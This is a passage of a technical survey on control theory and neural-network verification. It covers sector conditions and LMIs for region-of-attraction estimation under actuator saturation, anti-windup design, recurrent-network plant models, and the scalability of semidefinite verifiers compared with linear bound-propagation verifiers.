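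They tested the list on a model of a car's active suspension with an uncertain parameter and a control force that saturates at 100 N. The task was to find the smallest invariant ellipsoid. They compared their five constraints with a dead-zone sector condition tightened to the local range.

| | Fitted constraints | Local sector |
|---|---|---|
| Objective, all variables in the analysis | 30.95 | 41.73 |
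| Objective, projected ellipsoid | 9.71 | 14.60 |

The objective is −log det of the matrix that defines the ellipsoid, so smaller values mean smaller ellipsoids. If the ellipsoid has the usual form xᵀPx ≤ 1 and the logarithm is natural, the volume is proportional to the exponential of half the objective. The projected ellipsoid from the fitted constraints then has less than a tenth of the volume of the other ellipsoid and lies entirely inside it.

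The sector conditions for saturation and the dead-zone are the same inequality, so describing saturation instead of the dead-zone cannot explain the gain. The gain could come from the fitted quadratics or from the output limit 1 − y² ≥ 0, which a sector does not include. Khalife and colleagues do not report a run with both the local sector and the output limit, which together already give the best bound for a single saturation. That run would show how much the fitting itself contributes.

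## How does a state-dependent sector condition prove stability under actuator limits?

An actuator with limited output cannot return an exponentially unstable plant to rest from every state, so engineers look for a region of attraction, a set of starting states from which the system returns to rest. With the generalized sector condition, they can find one by solving a semidefinite program.

### Why only some starting states can recover

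Consider x⁺ = Ax + B sat(u), and suppose that A has an eigenvalue λ with |λ| > 1. Let ℓ be a row vector with ℓA = λℓ, and follow the single number p = ℓx:

p⁺ = λp + ℓB sat(u).

Each entry of sat(u) has magnitude at most 1, so the last term has magnitude at most β, the sum of the magnitudes of the entries of ℓB. If |p| > β/(|λ| − 1), then |p⁺| ≥ |λ||p| − β > |p| for any controller. For the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + sat(u), the bound is 1/0.2 = 5, so the limit found with u = −0.7x applies to every controller.

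This argument restricts the state only in the unstable directions. Mironchenko, Prieur and Wirth (2019), in *Local stabilization of an unstable parabolic equation via saturated controls*, show the same for a heat equation, whose state is a temperature profile. They split the profile into infinitely many components, only finitely many of which fail to decay without control, and the controller reacts to those. If these components return to zero whenever they start in some set S, the full profile also returns to zero, however large its other components are.

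Mironchenko and colleagues also note that if the largest region of attraction is not the whole space, no single exponential rate of decay holds throughout it. In the loop x⁺ = 1.2x − sat(0.7x), for example, the actuator comes off its limit after 7 steps from x = 4, but after 33 steps from x = 4.99.

The global sector [0, 1] cannot prove stability here because it also admits an actuator that is switched off. By a lemma in *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (La Bella, Farina and colleagues, 2024), the corresponding LMI has a solution only if the system without the limit and the system without the saturated term are both stable and share a quadratic energy function.

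The global test can fail even when every starting state recovers. In x⁺ = x − sat(0.5x), the state always moves towards zero, by at most 1 per step, so it converges from everywhere. With the actuator off, however, the state does not move, so its energy does not decrease.

### The condition and its proof

For any command v and any number s with |s| ≤ 1,

dz(v)·(sat(v) − s) ≥ 0.

This inequality holds because sat(v) is the point of [−1, 1] closest to v. We can also check it directly. Within the limits, dz(v) is zero. Beyond them, sat(v) is 1 or −1, so sat(v) − s is either zero or has the same sign as dz(v).

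Since dz(v) = v − sat(v), the condition means that sat(v) lies between v and s. For v = 3 and s = 0.5, the output must lie between 0.5 and 3, and the true output is 1. The sector [0, 1] would allow anything from 0 to 3.

A larger s excludes more false outputs when v is positive, but a fixed s does not help when the energy function is quadratic. This is because the linear terms cancel only in a sum equivalent to the plain sector inequality, as they do with the exact description of saturation.

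Letting s depend on the state removes the linear term. If s = Hx for some row vector H, then

dz(v)·(sat(v) − Hx) ≥ 0

contains only terms of degree two. It holds wherever |Hx| ≤ 1, which is a strip around zero for one actuator.

We can think of Hx as a second feedback law that stays within the actuator's limits inside the strip. There, the real output sat(Kx) lies between the designed command Kx and Hx. If a convex energy function V decreases under both feedback laws, it also decreases under every output between them, including the real one. The solver must find H and V.

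### Building the test

With u = Kx and w = dz(Kx), the loop is

x⁺ = (A + BK)x − Bw.

Let V(x) = xᵀPx with P positive definite. We want V to decrease at each step from any nonzero state in the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1. The next state then also lies in the ellipsoid, so V keeps decreasing and the state converges to zero.

**The decrease inequality.** With several actuators, H has one row per actuator, and each actuator gets a positive multiplier τᵢ. Since sat(Kx) = Kx − w, the requirement is

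V(x⁺) − V(x) + 2 Σᵢ τᵢwᵢ((Kx)ᵢ − wᵢ − (Hx)ᵢ) < 0

for every pair (x, w) other than (0, 0). Where |(Hx)ᵢ| ≤ 1 for all i, the sum is not negative for the true w, so V(x⁺) is less than V(x).

The ellipsoid must lie inside the region where |(Hx)ᵢ| ≤ 1 for every actuator i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest value of Hᵢx on the ellipsoid is √(HᵢP⁻¹Hᵢᵀ), where Hᵢ is row i of H. The condition is therefore HᵢP⁻¹Hᵢᵀ ≤ 1 for each i.

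**The change of variables.** The decrease inequality contains products of unknowns, such as τᵢ times Hᵢ, and P times K if we are also designing the controller. Two steps make it linear. The Schur complement, a standard rule for block matrices, moves the quadratic term V(x⁺) into a larger matrix with P⁻¹ in its corner. We then multiply this matrix on both sides by the block-diagonal matrix with blocks W, S and I, where

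W = P⁻¹, S = diag(1/τᵢ), Y = KW, Z = HW.

The result must be positive definite:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| W | (Z − Y)ᵀ | (AW + BY)ᵀ |
| Z − Y | 2S | −SBᵀ |
| AW + BY | −BS | W |

The inclusion becomes a second LMI for each actuator. The matrix with rows (W, Zᵢᵀ) and (Zᵢ, 1) must be positive semidefinite, where Zᵢ is row i of Z. For an actuator limit of ū instead of 1, the last entry is ū².

Both conditions are linear in W, S, Y and Z. We substitute Y = KW to analyse a given controller, or leave Y free to design one and then recover K = YW⁻¹. To get a large ellipsoid, we can maximise log det W, which gives the largest volume, or maximise γ subject to W ⪰ γI, which gives the ellipsoid that contains the largest ball. La Bella and colleagues write the condition with +Hx instead of −Hx, which only changes the sign of H because the region |Hx| ≤ 1 is symmetric.

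### The scalar plant

Let x⁺ = 1.2x + sat(−kx) with k = 0.7, and try to certify |x| ≤ r. The largest H that the inclusion allows is 1/r in magnitude, so we set H = −1/r. The output lies between −0.7x and −x/r, and the next state lies between

0.5x and (1.2 − 1/r)x.

Both ends are smaller than x in magnitude if 1.2 − 1/r < 1, that is, if r < 5. (The lower limit, 1.2 − 1/r > −1, matters only when r is below 0.46.) With the global sector, H = 0 and the second end becomes 1.2x, which is larger than x in magnitude.

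For r = 4 the ends are 0.5x and 0.95x. With n for the next state, the proof by multipliers is

x² − n² = 4(0.5x − n)(n − 0.95x) + 2.9(x − n)² + 0.1n².

The first product is the generalized sector condition, and the remaining terms are squares. In the variables of the LMI, W = 16, S = 8, Y = −11.2 and Z = −4, and the matrix is

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.2 | 8 |
| 7.2 | 16 | −8 |
| 8 | −8 | 16 |

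It is positive definite, with determinant 296.96. The inclusion matrix, with rows (16, −4) and (−4, 1), has determinant zero, so the interval [−4, 4] exactly fills the strip |Hx| ≤ 1.

For other values of r, let the two ends be ax and bx. A suitable multiplier exists whenever (1 − a²)(1 − b²) > 0 and |a| < 1, which here only requires b = 1.2 − 1/r to be below 1. The test therefore certifies every interval with r < 5. It fails at r = 5, and so does the true system, which stays at x = 5 because 1.2·5 − 1 = 5. For every gain k between 0.2 and 2.2, a = 1.2 − k is between −1 and 1 and the limit on r is the same, so a more aggressive controller cannot widen the region.

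### Where exactness is lost

The local sector [1/c, 1], which holds while |Kx| ≤ c, also certified this plant up to 5. It is the special case H = K/c, where the gentler feedback is the designed one scaled down by c. In a scalar system every H is a multiple of K, so the local sector is no more restrictive than a free H. With more states, a free H can point in a different direction from K.

Add a second, stable state that disturbs the command:

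x₁⁺ = 1.2x₁ + sat(u), x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂, u = −0.7x₁ − x₂.

For ellipses aligned with the coordinate axes and with a half-width of 4 in x₁, the test with H = K/c certifies a half-height in x₂ of at most about 1.75, reached near c = 3.3. With H = (−0.25, 0), it certifies every half-height below 3. This freely chosen H gives no weight to x₂, which needs no control, so x₂ can be large without violating |Hx| ≤ 1.

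The true region is much larger in this direction. From (0, 20), the first state goes to −1, −2.2, −3.64 and −4.32, then turns back and converges, but no ellipse that this test can certify contains (0, 20). The generalized condition always allows sat(v) = v, so the energy must also decrease for the loop without limits. That loop maps (0, x₂) to (−x₂, x₂/2), which must then also lie in the ellipse. Since no recoverable state has |x₁| ≥ 5, a certified ellipse can contain (0, x₂) only if |x₂| < 5. At x₂ = 20, the real system stays recoverable because the limit cuts the command from −20 to −1, but the test also requires the energy to decrease for the uncut command.

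The shape of the certified set is another source of loss, since the true region is generally not an ellipsoid. With several actuators, combining their inequalities with separate multipliers adds a third loss, which the convex-hull description avoids. Tingshu Hu and Zongli Lin, who published a book on actuator saturation in 2001, use this description in place of a sector inequality. Each vector in the description contains, for each actuator, either the designed command or the corresponding entry of Hx. With m actuators this gives 2ᵐ vectors, and sat(Kx) lies in their convex hull. The energy decreases in the real loop if it decreases for each of the 2ᵐ linear feedbacks.

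The hull test succeeds whenever the sector test does, because all 2ᵐ vectors satisfy the sector inequalities with equality, so a sector proof covers them. With one actuator the two tests are equivalent, since the S-procedure is exact for a single inequality. With ten actuators, the hull test needs 1,024 matrix inequalities to prove the decrease, while the sector test needs a single larger inequality.

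### Origins in anti-windup design

La Bella and colleagues credit the generalized condition to a 2005 paper on anti-windup design by João Manoel Gomes da Silva and Sophie Tarbouriech. Many controllers contain an integrator, which adds up the tracking error over time. While the actuator is at its limit, the error persists and the sum keeps growing, so the controller keeps commanding full force long after it should have stopped, a problem called windup. An anti-windup controller feeds the cut-off part of the command, dz(u), back into its own state.

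The condition suits this problem because the anti-windup gain E multiplies w. Once x includes the controller's state, the matrix multiplying w changes from −B to −B + E. This matrix appears in the LMI only in the product (−B + E)S, so substituting Q = ES keeps the program linear, and the gain is then E = QS⁻¹. Solving the program gives both the gain and a region in which the loop is stable.

The 2011 book *Stability and Stabilization of Linear Systems with Saturating Actuators*, by Tarbouriech, Germain Garcia, Gomes da Silva and Isabelle Queinnec, became the usual reference. *Static output feedback stabilization of uncertain rational nonlinear systems with input saturation* (Alves Lima, Madeira and colleagues, 2021) restates a version from the book in which s is any auxiliary signal within the limits, and applies it to plants whose equations are ratios of polynomials. There, s is a combination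 of the state and nonlinear functions of the state, with coefficients that may also vary with the state. This gives the solver more freedom than a fixed H, but requires LMIs at every corner of a chosen region.

Alves Lima and Tarbouriech (2024), in *Dynamic allocation function design in the presence of magnitude saturating inputs*, return to anti-windup for systems with more actuators than they need, such as satellites with many small thrusters. An allocator divides the desired force among the thrusters. One program designs the allocator and the anti-windup gains for both the allocator and the controller. They describe characterising the region of attraction exactly as an open problem, so the practical aim remains a good inner estimate.

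### Recurrent networks as plant models

A recurrent network with a saturating activation has the same structure as a plant with a limited actuator. La Bella and colleagues study models of the form

x⁺ = A₀x + B_u u + B_σ σ(C₀x + D_u u),

which engineers fit to measured data and then control with u = Kx. Each σᵢ is an increasing function with values in [−1, 1], slope 1 at zero and no chord steeper than 1. Examples are saturation itself, the hyperbolic tangent and y/(1 + |y|).

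All such functions satisfy the global sector condition σ(v)(v − σ(v)) ≥ 0, but in general only saturation satisfies the generalized condition. For example, the hyperbolic tangent violates it at v = 1 with s = 1, where the product is (1 − 0.762)(0.762 − 1) ≈ −0.057. The hyperbolic tangent is smaller in magnitude than its input even for 0 < |v| < 1, where saturation leaves the input unchanged.

La Bella and colleagues propose two replacements. In the auxiliary-function method, they treat the sigmoid as a saturation with an error, ψ(v) = sat(v) − σ(v). The saturation obeys the generalized condition, and the error obeys a sector condition of its own,

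ψ(v)(θv − ψ(v)) ≥ 0,

where θ is the largest value of ψ(v)/v. For the hyperbolic tangent, the maximum is at v = 1 and θ = 1 − tanh 1 ≈ 0.238. For y/(1 + |y|) the formula gives 0.5. The paper prints 0.52, which is also valid but slightly looser. The stability test is a single LMI with one extra row and column per neuron.

In the sector-narrowing method, they use

σ(v) ≥ h(v − σ(v)) for 0 < v ≤ v̄(h),

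and the mirror image for negative v. This is the local sector [h/(1 + h), 1]. For the hyperbolic tangent and h = 1, the lower slope is ½ and v̄ is about 1.92. A larger h gives a tighter sector on a shorter range. The LMI contains the product of h and another unknown, so the algorithm first finds a value of h that works, then raises it step by step, solves an LMI each time and keeps the largest region.

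The sector-narrowing test has a solution whenever the system's linearisation at zero is stable, although the region may be tiny. The auxiliary-function test may have no solution for a given sigmoid, even when the linearisation is stable. Its error sector holds on the whole line, so even near zero it allows the activation to have any slope from 1 − θ to 1. For the hyperbolic tangent, the loop must therefore be stable for every slope from 0.76 to 1.

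The scalar plant shows how much this can matter. Replace the saturation with a hyperbolic tangent:

x⁺ = 1.2x − tanh(0.7x).

The true region of attraction is |x| < 4.99, and the narrowed sector certifies every interval up to this limit. With the auxiliary function, the worst allowed next state is (1.2 − 1/r + 0.7θ)x, which is smaller than x only for r below about 2.73.

La Bella and colleagues found the opposite order in their example, a simulated process that neutralises the pH of a chemical solution by adjusting the flow of an alkaline liquid. They fitted an echo state network, a recurrent network in which training adjusts only the output weights, to 30,000 samples taken every 25 seconds with the flow between 14.35 and 16.35 mL/s. The network had three states and reached a fit of 73%. The controller combined state feedback with an integrator, so the global test had no solution.

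Both regional tests produced controllers, and the one using the auxiliary function certified a larger region at comparable performance. Performance was measured by δ, a bound on the effect of disturbances on the tracking error and control effort. Raising δ from 5 to 20 enlarged the certified region in both methods. On the original process model with a target of pH 7, the controllers with lower δ gave smoother responses with less overshoot.

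In the pH example, the auxiliary function gave the larger region but ran into numerical problems when the network had more than three states. Sector narrowing found a controller at every size tested, up to 50 states.

### Network controllers with a limited output

The generalized condition does not depend on how the controller computes its command. Let v(x) be the output of a neural network that drives one actuator, so that x⁺ = Ax + B sat(v(x)). For any H with |Hx| ≤ 1 on the region, sat(v(x)) lies between v(x) and Hx. If V is convex, then

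V(x⁺) ≤ max{V(Ax + Bv(x)), V((A + BH)x)}.

Clipping the network's output therefore cannot spoil a stability proof for the unclipped loop, provided that some linear feedback within the limits decreases the same energy function. For example, the ReLU controller

v(x) = −0.7·max(0, x) + 0.5·max(0, −x)

takes the unclipped scalar plant to 0.5x for positive x and to 0.7x for negative x. With the fallback −x/r, the clipped loop converges from every |x| < 5.

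In a semidefinite program, the common vector holds the state, the outputs of the hidden neurons and the dead-zone w. The command v is linear in the outputs of the last hidden layer, so w(v − w − Hx) ≥ 0 is still quadratic. Constraints on the hidden neurons describe the rest of the network. Such a program could prove convergence, whereas the clipped-controller example, which replaced the limit with two ReLU layers, proved only that a square is invariant. With several actuators, the energy has to decrease for every mixture of network commands and fallback commands.

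*Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami, 2025) avoids the generalized condition by bounding the whole network at once. It assumes a positive system, one whose states stay nonnegative if they start nonnegative, and computes a lower slope matrix Σ₁ and an upper slope matrix Σ₂ for the network on a bounded range of inputs. The feedback system is then stable if A + BΣ₁C has no negative off-diagonal entries and A + BΣ₂C is stable, where C maps the state to the network's input.

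This takes much less computation than searching for multipliers, and Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues report larger regions than an earlier method based on integral quadratic constraints. But few plants are positive. The group's energy-based procedure also checks the decrease only at sampled points on the boundary of each ellipsoid. The decrease could fail between those points, so this check alone is weaker than an LMI certificate.

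### Design from data

The same S-procedure can also handle a plant whose matrices are unknown. Seuret and Tarbouriech first solve the problem for a known model with a bounded disturbance d, x⁺ = Ax + B sat(u) + d. The disturbance generally prevents the state from converging to zero, so they look for two ellipsoids of the same shape such that the state converges from anywhere in the larger one to the smaller one and stays there.

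The decrease condition becomes V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − μ)V(x) + μ/ε, where μ lies between 0 and 1 and the small ellipsoid is V(x) ≤ 1/ε. V must therefore decrease at the next step whenever the state is outside this ellipsoid. The optimization problem multiplies μ by other unknowns, but it becomes an LMI once μ is fixed, so it is solved repeatedly for different values of μ. Increasing μ gives a better estimate of where the state ends up but a smaller region of attraction.

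Their example has two states, one actuator with limit 5, and

A = rows (0.8, 0.5) and (−0.4, 1.2), B = (0, 1).

Without control, its oscillations grow by about 8% per step. With μ = 0.4 and disturbances of squared length at most 0.05, the large ellipse extends to about 8.9 in x₁ and 5.2 in x₂, and the small one to about 1.0 and 0.58.

When A and B are unknown, the designer records the state, the force the actuator actually delivered and the next state. Each sample satisfies the plant equation up to the disturbance, so a bound on the total disturbance energy gives a quadratic inequality on the matrix (A, B). This inequality describes all the plants that could have produced the data. Another multiplier, η, combines it with the LMI, so one controller and one ellipsoid work for all these plants. The data must vary enough to determine all the unknown entries of A and B, which here takes at least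 three samples.

Seuret and Tarbouriech tried 5 and 20 samples. Both gave smaller regions than the known model, and 20 samples gave larger regions than 5. With 5 samples, the region was smaller for a squared disturbance bound of 0.05 than for 0.1. They suggest that the randomly drawn data happened to determine the plant less well in the 0.05 case. The certified region thus depends on the particular experiment as well as on the plant.

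*Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems with State-Dependent Representation* extends this approach to nonlinear plants x⁺ = A(x)x + B(x) sat(u). On a ball of radius r around zero, each entry of A(x) and B(x) has a minimum and a maximum. The LMI with s = Hx must hold for every combination of these values, which ensures that it holds for every matrix in between. When the plant is unknown, the designer supplies a library of functions that could appear in its equations, and noisy data restrict their possible coefficients.

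The certified region is the overlap of an ellipsoid where |Hx| stays within the limit and a ball where the bounds on the entries are valid. A smaller r tightens those bounds but also shrinks the ball. The paper gives the theorem for saturated inputs, but the comparisons and the quadrotor experiment in its main text use the version without saturation. It cites a 2026 *Automatica* paper by Ferrante and co-authors on stabilising linear systems with saturating actuators from data.

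## Have these constraints been tested, and at what network size do they still work?

All the constraints in the earlier sections have proofs, but most experiments in semidefinite verification use plain ReLU networks, following Fazlyab and colleagues, who used ReLU in every experiment, including the one on a clipped controller. For max-pooling, the published semidefinite results are mostly Lipschitz bounds, such as those for LeNet-5, rather than proofs about a given set of inputs.

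### The DeepSDP comparison

Fazlyab and colleagues ran their comparison on random networks with ten inputs and up to five hidden layers, using 100 networks per depth and keeping each input within 0.2 of 1. The table gives the average bounds on the largest output and the average running times in seconds.

| Hidden layers | Exact (integer programming) | DeepSDP | Earlier semidefinite relaxation | Linear programming |
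|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 (0.04) | 1.12 (0.82) | 1.13 (0.55) | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 (25.96) | 2.52 (8.26) | 2.74 (4.71) | 7.62 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 (34.18) | 12.21 (31.20) | 50.60 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 (78.95) | 54.15 (94.74) | 368.65 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 (164.63) | 266.3 (207.77) | 3004.9 |

At five layers, DeepSDP's bound was 18% below that of the earlier relaxation by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018). The linear program took negligible time, but its bound at that depth was almost 14 times DeepSDP's.

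DeepSDP's bound grows more than fourfold with each layer after the second, and without exact values we can't tell how much of that growth reflects the true value. The paper also doesn't state how many neurons each layer has in this test. The largest network whose size it states has four hidden layers of 100 neurons each and only two inputs. Azuma and colleagues describe DeepSDP as less accurate than other verification methods.

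### What sets the cost

Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio state in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* that each step of an interior-point solver, the standard kind, takes time of order n³m + n²m² + m³ and memory of order n² + m² for a matrix with n rows and m constraints.

The number of constraints often matters more than the number of neurons. A network with 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs of neurons. If m is the number of multipliers, a dense table of m² numbers takes about 2 terabytes with one multiplier per pair and 8 megabytes with one per neuron. Fazlyab and colleagues found that pairs across layers tightened their bounds a great deal, while pairs within a layer did not. They also found that most pairs were redundant, but had no way to tell in advance which ones would help.

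A leaky ReLU takes the same amount of computation as a ReLU, but pooling takes more. For a layer of 1,000 windows of size 2×2, with 4,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a tree of pairwise maxima adds 2,000 variables and 9,000 constraints. Selector weights with their limits add 4,000 variables and 45,000 constraints. By the formula above, each solver step then takes about 28 times as long as with the tree, and the m² table grows from 0.65 to 16 gigabytes. Clipping takes much less computation than pooling because a controller has few outputs.

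### Splitting the matrix layer by layer

Each layer of a feed-forward network depends only on the one before it. Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*, use this to replace the single large matrix with one smaller matrix per pair of neighbouring layers. Neighbouring matrices must agree on the entries they share, and a theorem on sparse matrices guarantees that the optimum doesn't change. For images of 784 pixels and five hidden layers of 200 neurons, the largest of the smaller matrices has 985 rows, compared with 1,785 for the single matrix.

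Adding the upper edge of the triangle relaxation makes the semidefinite program at least as tight as both the triangle relaxation and the original semidefinite relaxation. The edge also forces the output of an inactive ReLU to zero, so that ReLU's row and column can be removed from the program's matrix.

The method covers only ReLU, but the split also works for the other layers with suitable variables. For a leaky ReLU with input z = Wx + b, the equation (y − αz)(y − z) = 0 involves only two neighbouring layers, as long as the program stores y. If it stores only the ReLU part r of the bypass form, each term αz depends on all earlier layers and the split fails. An inactive leaky ReLU should also keep its row, since substituting αz into the next layer would link three layers. Pooling can be treated as a separate layer, but DeepSDP's constraints between distant layers are incompatible with the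 split.

Lan and colleagues add branch-and-bound, which divides a problem into cases and bounds each one. A semidefinite relaxation works with averages, so the average of t² can exceed the square of the average of t. If t lies in [l, u] and the program includes the chord of the parabola as an upper bound, the excess is at most (u − l)²/4, so halving the interval cuts that limit to a quarter.

The remaining question is which t to split. An equation pq = 0 between linear terms can be written as

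¼(p + q)² − ¼(p − q)² = 0,

and only the negative square needs attention, because the relaxation already handles the positive one. Lan and colleagues find such directions for ReLU from eigenvectors. The identity suggests choices for the other layers too. For a leaky ReLU, p − q is (1 − α)z, so we split the neuron's input range. For the maximum of two numbers, we split the range of x₁ − x₂.

Their tests use fully connected ReLU networks on 100 images. The entries below show the percentage of images each method verified on the three medium-sized MNIST networks and the time per image in seconds. The attack column is an upper limit on the percentage that can be verified, because an adversarial attack succeeded on the remaining images.

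| Hidden layers | Attack limit | One large matrix | Layer by layer | With branch-and-bound | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 91 | 52 (6,760) | 75 (1,034) | 80 (1,379) | 78 (238) |
| 8 of 100 | 86 | 22 (2,148) | 35 (446) | 47 (625) | 69 (461) |
| 5 of 200 | 96 | 76 (25,850) | 92 (3,180) | 93 (3,875) | 84 (190) |

β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound and ran on a graphics processor. It was far ahead on the deepest network and behind on the widest, where the best semidefinite method needed about 20 times as long. None of these networks has more than 1,000 hidden neurons.

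### First-order and low-rank solvers

First-order solvers can also scale to larger networks because they avoid storing the large tables. They improve the multipliers by gradient steps and only multiply the matrix by vectors. SDP-FO, a 2020 solver of this kind, can run on convolutional ReLU networks. It accepts general quadratic constraints, so a leaky ReLU would need only new coefficients. But it converges slowly. In the comparison by Lan and colleagues, it took an estimated 17,230 seconds per image on a small MNIST network and verified nothing on the networks with five or eight hidden layers of 100 neurons.

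Low-rank solvers write the unknown matrix as UUᵀ, where U has only a few columns. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests one of these solvers. On a fully connected MNIST network, it verified 53% of images in about 0.3 hours per image, and adversarial attacks showed that at most 54% could be verified. It was too slow for the other eight networks, all convolutional. According to Chiu and colleagues, semidefinite solvers remain impractical above about 10,000 neurons, even with hardware acceleration.

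### Semidefinite bounds inside a linear verifier

Linear bound propagation replaces each nonlinear function with a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound, then carries these back through the network to the input. It is fast but treats neurons separately. Chiu and colleagues keep this procedure and use a semidefinite relaxation only to improve the constant term at each layer.

Suppose the inputs x of a ReLU layer satisfy ‖x‖ ≤ ρ. For any vectors c and g, they prove that

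cᵀReLU(x) ≥ gᵀx − ρ‖min{c − g, g, 0}‖,

where the minimum applies to each entry. When the ball has another centre, the formula has one extra parameter per layer, which the verifier tunes. Ordinary bound propagation encloses the ball in a box first. This can make the constant up to √n times larger for n neurons.

They state and test the result for ReLU only, but the bypass form extends it. Replacing c with (1 − α)c and g with g − αc gives, for a leaky ReLU layer,

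cᵀφ(x) ≥ gᵀx − ρ‖min{c − g, g − αc, 0}‖.

For the two leaky ReLUs with x₁² + x₂² ≤ 4 and α = 0.1, choosing c = (−1, −1) and g = (−0.55, −0.55) gives a constant of 0.9√2 ≈ 1.27. The full semidefinite program gave the same value, while the triangle relaxation gave 1.8.

The formula also covers a layer of maxima over separate pairs, since max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + √2·ReLU(u) with u = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The values of u for all pairs form a vector whose norm is at most that of x. For one pair in the unit disc, the bound on y = max(x₁, x₂) is y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 0.707. At x = 0 this gives 0.707, which again equals the semidefinite value. A 2×2 window needs a second round of maxima, and the set of possible inputs to that round is no longer a simple ball.

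The largest network in the tests has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. On it, the new method verified 63.5% of 200 images in 73 seconds each, compared with 5% for β-CROWN and 47.5% for the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. Attacks showed that no method could verify more than 72.5%. Chiu and colleagues had retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz constants and limited the length of the perturbations, which is the case the method is built for. On the small MNIST network, the only one on which the low-rank solver finished, the new method verified 32.5% of images, about 20 percentage points fewer than the low-rank solver and fewer than several linear verifiers with branch-and-bound.

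### How linear verifiers handle the maximum

A lower bound on a maximum is easy to find. Any weighted average of the inputs will do, provided the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The upper bound is harder. Let input 1 have the highest upper limit u₁, and let M be the highest upper limit among the others. If M lies between l₁ and u₁, the maximum is at most max(x₁, M), which is convex in x₁, so its chord is a valid bound:

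y ≤ M + ((u₁ − M)/(u₁ − l₁))(x₁ − l₁).

With x₁ in [−1, 2] and every other input at most 1, this gives y ≤ 1 + (x₁ + 1)/3. If l₁ ≥ M, then y = x₁.

*Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) introduces MaxLin, which also chooses its linear bounds from the two highest limits of the inputs. It reports certified bounds up to 110.60% better than those of earlier tools and speedups of up to 5.13 times. *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) claims to give the first linear bounds for max-pooling that are provably the tightest for each neuron.

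A neuron may have more than one tightest linear bound. If y = max(x₁, x₂) and both inputs lie in [−1, 1], then y ≤ 1, y ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 and y ≤ 1 + x₁ + x₂ are all valid. All three equal 1 at the centre of the box, so they leave the same volume between the bound and the function, and no linear bound leaves less. At (−0.5, −0.5), however, they give 1, 0.5 and 0. Which is best depends on the layers that follow. A linear verifier has to pick one or tune a mixture, whereas a semidefinite program can use several at once.

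### Verifiers on networks with these layers

The yearly competition VNN-COMP gives a view of what current tools attempt. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The next edition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. Four of these benchmarks list max-pooling among their layers:

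| Benchmark | Nonlinear layers | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | ReLU, max-pooling | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 |
| Traffic signs | sign, max-pooling | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 |
| CCTSDB | ReLU, max-pooling, clipping | 100,000 | 2 | 39 |
| Collins Aerospace | leaky ReLU, max-pooling, squaring | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 6 |

Together they contain 108 of the 3,618 instances, or 3%. Only the six Collins instances list leaky ReLU. Just two input numbers vary in CCTSDB, so a tool can split the input region into small pieces and may not need tight constraints for each layer.

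None of the 13 tool descriptions mentions semidefinite programming. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound and mixed-integer programming, and its library has linear bounds for max-pooling. Other tools use zonotopes or star sets, shapes that enclose a layer's possible outputs. Five tools entered every benchmark, but a tool loses no points for answering "unknown", so entering a benchmark doesn't show that a tool can solve it.

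No study appears to compare semidefinite and linear verifiers on the same pooling network. Such a comparison, on a network small enough for both, would show whether the semidefinite verifier's tighter description of the maximum is worth the extra running time.

### From approximate matrices to a proof

A semidefinite solver works in floating-point arithmetic and stops when its errors are small. The multipliers may be slightly inaccurate, and the final matrix, which should be negative semidefinite, may have a positive eigenvalue of 10⁻⁸. That output is not a proof, but we can usually repair it.

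First, set any negative multiplier that should be nonnegative to zero. Then rebuild the matrix M from the multipliers and the network's weights, and find a number δ ≥ 0 that is certainly at least as large as its largest eigenvalue. For a safety requirement cᵀf(x) ≤ d, the vector z of all inputs, neuron outputs and the constant 1 satisfies

2(cᵀf(x) − d) ≤ zᵀMz ≤ δ‖z‖².

If R is an upper limit on ‖z‖², then cᵀf(x) ≤ d + δR/2. If z has 1,000 entries between −10 and 10 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the correction δR/2 is about 0.0005. This step requires finite limits on every variable, including the outputs of pooling layers and any selector weights.

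In the ReLU example from the first section, proving y ≤ 1 for x in [−1, 1] required the multiplier on y(x − y) to be exactly 2. If a solver returns 1.998 instead, the matrix is no longer negative semidefinite for d = 1, but it is for d = 1.00000051. This gives a valid proof of the slightly weaker claim y ≤ 1.00000051.

Fast iterative methods approach the largest eigenvalue from below, so they can underestimate δ. It is safer to factorise δI − M and account for rounding errors, or to compute with exact fractions. SDP-FO builds the eigenvalue correction into its objective, so it can turn any intermediate multipliers into a valid bound.

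Stability proofs have no constant d to adjust, so they need a margin, which can come from requiring the matrix to be positive definite by more than the solver's error. In the example with |x| ≤ 4, the decrease condition has such a margin, but the condition that keeps the interval inside the strip |Hx| ≤ 1 does not, so a rounding error could make it fail. Certifying |x| ≤ 3.99 instead gives that condition a margin too.

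An eigenvalue check can't detect an incorrect constraint, such as the pair constraints in LipSDP or the misprinted matrix for the leaky ReLU. Testing each constraint on random inputs and their true outputs takes little computation and catches many such errors. A proof-assistant check like that of Khalife and colleagues is more rigorous.

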